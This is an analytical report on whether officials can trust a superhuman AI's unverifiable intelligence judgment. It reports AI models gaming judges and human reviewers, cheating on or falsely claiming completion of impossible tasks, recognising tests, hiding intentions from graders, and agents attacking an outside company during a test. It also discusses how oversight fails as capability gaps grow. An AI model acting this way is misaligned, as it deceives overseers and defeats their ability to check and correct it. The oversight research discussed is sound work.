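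The safest test is to record forecasts now and score them once the outcomes are known. During the two years before the inspection, the State X government could have its system forecast hundreds of events that will be settled within months, such as votes at the UN nuclear agency, missile tests and published trade figures. Officials should set the scoring rules in advance and store each forecast where neither the system nor its developer can change it. By the time the site opens, they would have a record that the system could not have improved by already knowing the outcomes.

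### Whether the record carries over to questions nobody can check

That record would show how well the system forecasts votes and trade figures, but officials want to know whether a building contains centrifuges. Nobody can directly test whether calibration carries over to questions like that while their answers are unknown, so the evidence comes from comparing calibration across different kinds of checkable questions.

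Friedman's officials were overconfident both about present facts, which he could check at once, and about future events, whether they used numbers or words. Encouragingly, a quick quiz on known facts may therefore reveal a bias that also affects judgments that take longer to check or are expressed in words. But the overconfidence was worse for future events, so the quiz would have shown the direction of the error but underestimated its size. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways, perhaps including difficulty.

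The Canadian analysts were more underconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, so a correction based on easy questions would have been too small for the hard ones. Most research on human judgment finds that people are more overconfident on hard questions. A government that knew only how its system did on easy questions therefore could not be sure whether to adjust the system's confidence up or down on hard ones.

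Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested transfer in AI models more directly in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained models to estimate the chance that they could answer a question correctly. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the estimates still helped separate those the models could answer from those they couldn't, but the models had trouble staying calibrated. These models are very old now, but if newer ones behave similarly, officials could put some trust in the State X system's ranking of which sites are more suspicious, and less in the figure of 90%.

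Questions that took a long time to settle would make a better test than votes or trade figures. Miller's judgments about nuclear programmes are examples, since analysts could not check many of them at the time. A system that was as well calibrated on these questions as on quickly settled ones would give officials a reason to think its record applies to State X. However, there are few such cases, and the government would have to use ones that are still secret, or a model trained only on older text.

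It could also ask the system for forecasts about State X that will be settled before the inspection, such as whether a named firm will order more of the same parts or whether a new power line will reach the site. If events the system gives a 90% chance happen only 60% of the time, officials should distrust its other figures about the site. If they happen 90% of the time, the system understands State X's purchases and building work well. It could still be wrong about what the purchases and building work are for, because none of these forecasts would test the step from that evidence to the plant.

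## How superhuman AI differs from a human analyst under review

Even if the AI had a good forecasting record, someone would have to review the last step of the State X report, the inference from purchases and building work to an enrichment plant. If a human analyst had made that inference, her reviewer would probably know about as much as she did and would have seen other people make similar mistakes. Someone reviewing a superhuman AI may have neither advantage.

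Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find AI errors harder to catch than human ones: training that rewards approval, mistakes unlike those people make, shared training, the volume of work, and arguments people cannot follow. They were writing about AI systems that do AI safety research, and they present the reasons mostly as expectations, with few measurements to support them. All five could also apply to an AI that writes intelligence assessments.

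### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

Training a model on human approval tends to remove the mistakes people notice and leave the ones they miss. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and reviewers would notice 80 of them. If training removes 70 of those 80, the model makes 30 mistakes, and reviewers notice 10 of them. The model makes fewer mistakes than before, but reviewers catch 33% of them instead of 80%.

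Such training can also make reviewers wrong more often overall. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested models that are now old. People checking the models' answers to questions reached the wrong verdict 42.9% of the time before the models were trained on human feedback and 58.5% after. For computer programs, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. In a similar case with an AI judge, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model arguing alone learned to impersonate others and to add remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Human analysts want approval too, but they usually have other reasons to get the answer right.

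An AI may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that designs a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might never check the file name.

An AI's strange mistakes can be easy to see. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents worked on the same questions as two existing papers, and researchers who had written those papers reviewed the results. They gave one AI paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer called the choice of methods "bizarre", and both complained that the writing was hard to follow. But these reviewers had already done the research themselves, which reviewers of a superhuman AI may be unable to do.

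Shared training makes a second AI less likely to notice the first one's mistake. A panel of nine models can be worth only about two independent judges. Bowkis and colleagues add that the overlap between errors can change suddenly. For example, many assessments might rely on the assumption that a covert plant needs a new power line. If State X finds a way to do without one, all those assessments could be wrong at once, even if their past errors had seemed unrelated.

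If an AI system makes as many errors per report as a human analyst but writes a hundred times as many reports, it will make a hundred times as many errors, and reviewers will have less time to find each one. Sending every report to a person may not help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that when a reviewer's capacity is limited, a larger number of dangerous actions get through if she is sent every case than if she is sent only some.

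An AI might also make arguments that people cannot follow, though this is more speculative. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an AI might use concepts no person has, or recognise a pattern across more documents than anyone could read. If the State X system's 90% figure came from such a pattern, an official would have no step in the reasoning to question.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite tests in which developers gave models impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. But the testers knew that any claim of success had to be false, and officials reviewing the State X report have no such knowledge.

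### Equals with careers to protect

Intelligence agencies have been able to review analysis partly because at least one reviewer could usually have done the work. In 2002, the Energy Department could challenge the claim about Iraq's aluminium tubes because it employed the government's leading centrifuge experts. Reviewers without that expertise could have criticised the claim's wording, but probably not its engineering. A president reading a one-page summary lacked the analysts' expertise, but he could rely on earlier reviewers who had it. When the analyst is a superhuman AI, the government may have no reviewer who could have done the work.

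The other condition is that an analyst who invents evidence can lose her job and her colleagues' trust. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that the law and economics of delegation developed around people. They rely on incentives before a task, monitoring during it and enforcement afterwards. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), anyone who wants to change an AI's incentives must either understand what motivates it or assume that it responds as people do. Neither is a safe basis for trusting the State X report. A government can still penalise the company that sold the system, but the company may not know that the report is wrong either.

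Having a career at stake has not always improved analysts' work. The Canadian forecasters may have been underconfident because they had to defend their work to managers, and some US analysts have reportedly avoided conclusions that could bring retaliation. A model has no career at stake, but a developer could create a similar bias by training it to please officials.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

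Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much a gap in ability matters. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. Each model received separate Elo ratings for the two roles. If G is the overseer's rating at a game and H is its opponent's, the overseer's chance of winning is

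1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer 200 points behind should win 24% of the time, and one 800 points behind only 1%.

These are gaps in skill at one game, which may be larger or smaller than the gap in general ability. On one set of debate questions, general ability helped judges but barely helped debaters. In a game about hiding harmful code in a program, it helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because more capable attackers wrote working harmful code more often. Inspectors were no more likely to miss that working code than a weaker attacker's.

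Engels and colleagues also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The chain works only if every link holds, so a chain of three links that each hold 80% of the time works only 51% of the time. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 9% to 14% of the time in three of the games, even with the best number of links.

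The 52% estimate for debate is hardly better than no oversight, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The estimates come from simulated games between older models, with no human overseers, so officials could not apply the percentages directly to State X.

Later work raises the possibility that the overseer's skill matters more than the gap. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained very small models on school maths problems, rewarding them when an AI judge that could not see the correct answers accepted theirs. The table gives results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size) and three judges from the same family.

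| Judge's parameters | Answers accepted, before and after training | Answers correct, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The judges accepted more answers even though the model had not become more accurate. In another run, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

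Wang twice compared a judge far ahead of the model it supervised with a judge only slightly ahead. Both times, the judge with the larger lead gave way sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. If the capability gap were decisive, that judge should have resisted longer. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, the judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less (correlation −0.69). But 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of the gap, and nearly all the judges were at least as capable as the models they judged. The results give officials a reason to improve their own skill, but don't show that it would be enough with a superhuman system.

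Help from another AI works only under certain conditions. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic helped a weak judge if the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Where debate failed, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a judge prevented from reasoning step by step was much easier to fool than the normal judge, but gained more from extra rounds of argument.

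Formal checks seem more reliable than AI judges at detecting deception by larger agents. *FormalJudge* (2026) reports that ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the deceiving agents grew larger, while a method based on formal verification stayed above 90% accuracy. Such a method needs a rule precise enough for a program to check. It could test whether a report matches a shipping record, but nobody has such a rule for recognising a disguised centrifuge hall.

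Most of these experiments used weak AI models in place of human reviewers, and people may do better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives its main finding in its title.

### When people review an AI's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review the work of an AI agent that browses the web, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants supervised the agent on everyday tasks, such as working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task ended in a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

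In the second study, participants used a summary to judge finished answers. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when the summary was a flow chart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks also differed. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

The third study tested a new display built around the list of requirements and assumptions. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% with the standard display, a difference too small to mean much. They found errors faster with the new display, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the standard display. A neat list of assumptions in the State X report could likewise make officials more confident without making them more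 accurate.

These participants could have done the tasks themselves, and in the third study they had a browser to do them with. Reviewers who see only a result are worse off. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a study in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on what its program visibly did. The agent never fully completed a task, because many faults in the code could produce the same visible result.

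Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, argue that human review of AI analysis defeats its own purpose. An officer who receives a risk score can combine it with what she knows about the case. But if an AI writes the whole analysis, she can find its errors only if she already knows the right analysis, in which case she did not need the AI's version, or if she works it out herself, which repeats the work the AI was supposed to save her. They recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have tested it on specific police tasks.

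The argument is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer, such as a page in a supplier's catalogue, often takes less work than finding it. Officials can also redo a random sample of reports. If 10% of a system's reports contain a serious error, redoing 30 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. But the sample does not show whether the State X report contains such an error, and officials must be able to redo the work they sample. The argument is most convincing for the steps that nobody in the government could take alone.

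Access to the AI's working records can greatly help reviewers find errors. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted errors in a paper about an AI's research and gave reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers with only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 errors each. Four others, who could also question an AI auditor with access to the full record, found an average of 3.5. In a separate test of how well the auditor identified false claims, it scored 0.97 out of 1 with the full record and 0.27 with only the report.

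Both tests used false claims that the record contradicted. If the State X system mistook cooling equipment for part of a centrifuge hall and faithfully recorded that identification, an auditor comparing the report with the record would find no conflict. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of 72 student research projects in which AI reviewers reliably caught technical faults but missed problems of interpretation and context. The State X system's final step, concluding that the site is a plant, is mainly interpretation.

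### What officials can do with a model but not with an analyst

Officials can ask a model the same question a thousand times without it remembering its earlier answers. People may remember theirs, so researchers waited about seven months before asking fingerprint examiners to judge the same prints again. Officials can also change one fact in the evidence they give a model, leave everything else the same, and see whether its conclusion changes. They can't do this reliably with an analyst who has already read the evidence. Once she has seen an intercepted order for centrifuge parts, she can't go back to what she would have thought without it.

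With many repetitions, even a small influence becomes detectable. Suppose the State X system's answers vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Ten runs with the minister's opinion in the instructions and ten without it would reliably detect a difference only if it were about 13 points or larger. A thousand runs of each would reliably detect a difference of just over one point.

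Changing facts one at a time can mislead, however. If the pump deliveries and the intercepted order are each enough to produce a 90% answer, removing either one leaves the answer at 90%, so both seem irrelevant. Removing both might lower it to 30%. Officials therefore need to test some combinations, but not all, since 20 facts would require more than a million versions. They also have to remove each fact everywhere it appears, because a trade report, for example, might mention the pumps too.

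Researchers can return an AI system to an earlier stage of its work, which an agency cannot do with an analyst who has read a misleading report. In one run by Queen and colleagues, an AI auditor found that the system had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. The researchers restored the version saved before the download and repeated the later work with stricter controls.

Weaker judges can also use comparisons. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used models from one half-year to judge models from the next. The older models' judgments predicted the newer models' performance better when the judges compared answers in pairs than when they scored each answer separately. For State X, officials could have an older model compare several of the system's assessments of the same evidence, though even the best assessment could be wrong.

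So far, researchers have mainly used this freedom to study how models behave in general. In Anthropic's experiments with hints, changing one detail exposed influences that were missing from the models' stated reasoning. The chess tests used thousands of altered positions to find rare mistakes. Officials could apply the same methods to a single assessment with little new technology, if they had access to the exact system and enough computing time. But a model may behave differently if it detects that the altered files are a test.

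Examining a model's internal activity is harder, and Relins and Birks call this work experimental and far from ready for practical use. It is also better suited to catching lies than honest mistakes. A probe may detect a difference between what a model has worked out and what it writes, but if the model has misread a photograph, there may be no such difference.

These advantages make up for some of the losses, but they help officials more in finding out what influenced an answer than in finding out whether it is right. Officials can test a model directly for improper influence, which partly substitutes for trusting an analyst who has a reputation to protect. They might learn, for example, that removing the intercepted order lowers the probability from 90% to 50%. To decide whether the order deserves that much weight, they still need someone who knows what ordinary factories buy, because repeating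 the question cannot supply that knowledge.

### Whether human institutions are a useful guide

People who favour the comparison with human institutions, such as yondonfu, point out that managers have long supervised specialists who know more than they do. According to *Governing AI Agents*, AI agents create problems similar to those of human agents, but the usual remedies will probably not be enough. Human review is also imperfect. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that peer review in science catches fewer errors than people commonly assume. In one audit of 340 statistical claims, an AI agent and human checkers agreed on 86%, and a third check of the disagreements found errors on both sides. Oversight of an AI system therefore doesn't have to be perfect to match the oversight many human experts receive.

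Relins and Birks think that comparing an AI model to a human analyst is misleading. When an officer reviews a colleague's analysis, sound reasoning gives her some grounds for trusting the conclusion. But they argue that a model's persuasiveness is independent of its reliability, and that one may even rise as the other falls. An officer who reads a model's analysis the way she reads a colleague's will trust the model too much.

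Bowkis and colleagues take a position between these views. They think human judgment has limits that no procedure removes, so they doubt that better reviewer training or structured discussion will be enough. One form of structured discussion is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. But they think forecasting and safety engineering may offer useful ways to combine related evidence, such as drawing a network that shows which pieces of evidence depend on one another, so that nobody counts a shared assumption more than once.

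They also propose an experiment that could settle part of the dispute. Researchers would choose questions that experts can answer but other people cannot judge well, then measure which review methods help the non-experts. For example, the State X government could use old assessments of sites that inspectors have since visited. Officials with no nuclear training would decide which assessments to accept, some with the review method being tested and others without it.

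If the method helped, it would have narrowed the gap between a layperson and a nuclear analyst. The gap between nuclear analysts and a superhuman AI may be wider, so the government should repeat the experiment with its best analysts reviewing the AI's own reports on inspected sites. But there are few such sites, and they may be easier to judge than State X.

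## Deciding how far to rely on a judgment that cannot be checked

The State X government cannot wait until someone has settled how far to trust its AI system, because doing nothing for two years is also a choice. How sure officials need to be depends on what they plan to do. They need to be surer before bombing a factory than before photographing it, because bombing an ordinary factory by mistake would do far more harm.

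### How sure is sure enough

Officials can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is acting when there is no plant, and a miss is failing to act when there is one. If p is the probability of a plant, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and the expected cost of not acting is p × the cost of a miss. Acting is the better choice when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

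Suppose ministers think that bombing an ordinary factory would be three times as bad as leaving a real plant alone. They should then strike only if the probability that the site is a real plant is above 75%. Extra surveillance is cheap and they can stop it at any time, so watching an ordinary factory might be only a quarter as bad as missing a real plant. The threshold for surveillance would then be 20%.

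The AI's 90% is above the thresholds for both surveillance and a strike. The system's past answers, which gave a likelihood ratio of 4, support only 50%, which is enough for surveillance but below the 75% needed for a strike. Officials can therefore order surveillance without deciding which figure to believe, but the decision to strike depends on which one they believe. If they are unsure, they would need to be at least 62.5% confident in the AI's figure to justify a strike, because 0.625 × 90% + 0.375 × 50% = 75%.

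Even if the 50% comes from a short record and the true probability could be anywhere from 29% to 71%, that whole range is high enough to justify surveillance and too low to justify a strike.

Surveillance could also end the argument over the strike. Suppose a new sensor would detect signs of enrichment 80% of the time if there is a plant and 10% of the time if there isn't.

| Probability before the sensor | If it finds signs | If it finds none |
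|---|---|---|
| 50% (the system's record) | 89% | 18% |
| 90% (the AI's claim) | 99% | 67% |

Whichever figure ministers start from, their estimate ends up above 75% if the sensor finds signs and below 75% if it finds none. This works only if the AI had not already used data from a similar sensor.

How bad each mistake would be is also a judgment. A minister who thinks that missing a plant would be three times as bad as bombing a factory needs only a 25% probability that the site is a plant, and would strike on the system's record alone. Two ministers can therefore agree on the probability and disagree about the strike. The rule also holds only if acting prevents all the harm from a plant. If surveillance would prevent only half of it, the threshold for surveillance rises from 20% to 33%.

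A forecaster who ignores the consequences of being wrong can be right nearly every time and still give bad advice. In a note to *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts repeats a story about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year the official rejected his colleagues' predictions of war, and he boasted of having been wrong only twice. If being unprepared for a world war is 100 times as bad as preparing for one that never comes, a government should prepare whenever the chance of war is above about 1%. War came in about 4% of his years, so his government should have prepared every year.

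### When the checks disagree

When a system passes one check and fails another, officials should ask how likely it would have been to pass each check if its report were wrong. They should not average the results, because a high grade for clear writing cannot make up for invented evidence.

Consistent answers are a poor substitute for a record. Suppose officials think there is an even chance that a new system with no record is reliable. A reliable system would detect 80% of plants and wrongly report one at about 2% of other sites, while an unreliable one would say "yes" half the time, whatever was in the building. The system's "yes" then raises the probability of a plant from 20% to 38%. If the system also answers every related question consistently, as 95% of reliable systems and 60% of unreliable ones would, the probability rises to 45%. That is well above the threshold for surveillance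 but well below the one for a strike.

A system with a good record may also contradict itself, as the State X system did when it put the probability of a plant at 90% and of no plant at 25%. Officials should use the answer to the question as they worded it when they built the record. They should also ask whether the contradiction means this site is harder to judge than the earlier ones.

A failed honesty test is more serious, because a deceptive source can build a good record on purpose. Officials should first repeat the test, since much of the case against Nosenko came from the CIA's own transcription errors. If the system fails again, they should stop using its judgments and rely only on facts they can confirm without it, such as the intercepted order.

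Sometimes several models agree and one human specialist objects. If the models share many errors, their agreement may be worth little more than one opinion. The specialist could still be wrong, but if she says that bottling factories buy the same parts, someone can call a supplier to check before ministers decide.

Officials should write down in advance which failed checks would rule out a strike. Otherwise, ministers who want a strike can point to whichever checks the system passed.

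### Betts's case that failures are inevitable

Betts thought that no set of checks could prevent serious intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous and reforms wear off. The usual remedies, such as devil's advocates and planning for the worst case, either take more time than leaders have or create new problems. Betts worked briefly on the National Security Council staff, and even in that junior post he never had time to read all the analysis relevant to his job.

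Planning for the worst produces false alarms. In May 1973, Israeli commanders thought an Arab attack was more likely than they did that October. No attack came. David Elazar, the chief of staff, had been wrong, and he complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October he was right, but he failed to persuade his colleagues.

A low threshold has the same drawback. If the State X government orders surveillance whenever the probability reaches 20%, up to four in five of these alarms could be false even if every probability is well calibrated. Officials should tell ministers to expect this, because otherwise they may lose faith in a system that is working properly.

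Some safeguards also conflict. A Senate committee criticised leaders for relying on the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis, a habit that contributed to the failure to foresee the Cyprus crisis of 1974. In October 1973, however, people dismissed signs of an attack because finished analysis had played down the chance of war. Betts also doubted that leaders could settle disputes by hearing both sides, because non-experts struggle to judge between experts who disagree. Giving each side equal resources would strengthen wrong arguments along with right ones. The same problems apply to a minister who watches two AI systems debate.

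He blamed the worst failures mainly on leaders, who often heard correct estimates and dismissed them. No test of the State X system would prevent this, because a minister can ignore a well-founded estimate of 50% as easily as a careless one of 90%.

Betts returned to these trade-offs in a 2007 book, *Enemies of Intelligence*. According to a review on the CIA's website, he warned that demanding "zero defects" would hinder useful reform, and he criticised the idea that better analytic procedures could prevent failures. For example, the Silberman–Robb commission had recommended more centres to bring analysts from different agencies together, and Betts pointed out that this could reduce competition between their analyses.

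One reply to Betts is that better methods could reduce the number of failures even if some are inevitable. Cutting serious failures from ten a decade to six, for example, would make the methods worth having. Betts's examples of disasters cannot show whether better methods have reduced failures. To find out, researchers would have to score successes and failures together, as Mandel and Barnes did in Canada.

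Ariel Levite also replied, in a 1987 book that compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. American codebreakers read Japanese naval messages before Midway, so the US Navy was waiting when the attack came. Levite concluded that good enough evidence can prevent surprise. But the United States was already at war with Japan, so its commanders needed less persuading. The State X case is more like Pearl Harbor, because ministers have to decide whether there is a threat at all.

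AI removes some of the drawbacks that worried Betts. A government can question a model a thousand times without annoying analysts or delaying their other work. But someone still has to read the results, and leaders have no more time than they had in 1978.

### Rules for AI in intelligence assessments

The US standards in ICD 203 apply to finished analysis whether or not an AI helped write it. In October 2024 the Biden administration added a framework for AI in national security, which prohibited agencies from issuing analysis based solely on AI output unless they clearly warned readers that it was.

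A minister who reads the warning knows to be careful but still has no way to find the error. The word "solely" also creates a large loophole, because an analyst who adds a paragraph to the State X report could argue that the rule no longer applies.

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned a study of the subject from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. The study, published in 2024, recommended training for analysts and decision-makers, and guidance on telling decision-makers about an AI's part in an assessment. These measures would help decision-makers ask better questions, but they would still need someone who could judge the answers.

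*Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) gives a view from inside the CIA, though not on the agency's behalf. It describes three phases of working with AI. At first, officers check the AI's output and add context. Later, the AI becomes a collaborator that helps develop hypotheses. Finally, it acts as a "strategic partner", while people concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions.

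Officers are therefore further from the evidence by the time the AI does the most difficult work. Grunspan and colleagues want them trained in data science and critical evaluation, but do not explain how an officer would check an assessment she could not have written. They also expect AI in the second phase to create data to fill gaps in the evidence. Unless the system marks such data clearly, an analyst could mistake an estimated delivery of pumps for a real one.

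### Safety cases before training continues

AI developers face a similar decision when they judge whether a model is safe enough to keep training. Some want to borrow the safety case from industries such as nuclear power. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use one to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy.

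OpenAI took up the idea after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which they train a model by rewarding its successes. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they may be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation.

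The evidence would come from several kinds of work. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to review training data both by hand and with AI agents, and to penalise models that cheat. It also wants them to track how often models recognise tests, set limits that would block a run, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for its reasoning could learn to hide its intentions there.

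OpenAI also wants staff to record dissents and hold pre-mortems, in which they imagine that a run has gone wrong and try to explain why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve the run. They know far more about AI than a minister knows about centrifuges, but they all work for the company that wants to train the model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

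These judges have rejected a model at least once. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was not always honest about what it had done, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Tests had revealed those faults, but a model that behaved well because it recognised the tests could still have a convincing safety case. The limits on test recognition may therefore matter more than a good average score.

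thezvi thinks that even the full list would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and worries about relying on a list of risks that people have thought of. He also wants developers to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That would give the judges more evidence, since attempts are likely to be more common than successes.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that safety engineering methods work for advanced AI at all. Engineers draw a boundary between the system and its surroundings, then argue that the system is safe under stated conditions. This is fairly easy for a bridge. But in July, OpenAI's agents attacked a company that was not part of their test, and a careful argument about the test environment could have left that company out.

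### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Another weakness of a safety case written by the developer is that the developer chooses what it contains. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, acknowledged this in September 2026, when he said of the company's risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help to assess models during training. *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (Outlook India) reports that Anthropic committed to this and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

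On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws mainly on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, with restricted staff contact |
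| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors can see training data, monitoring records and unreleased models. The *DiscoveryAgent* experiment suggests that this access provides much better evidence than a finished report. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential.

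The access still falls short of what Altman promised. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety group, says conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. But if a company chooses which employees outsiders may meet, it can hide a problem without falsifying any record.

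Even with good access, evaluators may miss a convincing error. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. He and his colleagues noticed some of these faults, but nobody knows how many they missed.

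Evaluators can more easily catch a company that breaks its own rules than one that follows them and reaches the wrong conclusion. They can use monitoring records to check a claim that OpenAI monitored every agent. But to decide whether a well-behaved model is safe, they have to make the same uncertain inference as OpenAI's staff. Apollo's question about whether anyone would detect a model's hidden intentions is therefore especially useful, because the answer would show how far to trust an evaluation that finds no problem.

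Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They argue that even a well-aligned system could escape human control if it went far beyond what people can understand. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the proof to focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

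The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its published figures come from internal code that outsiders cannot verify. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, accepts that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much harder for people to review without reaching the next limit.
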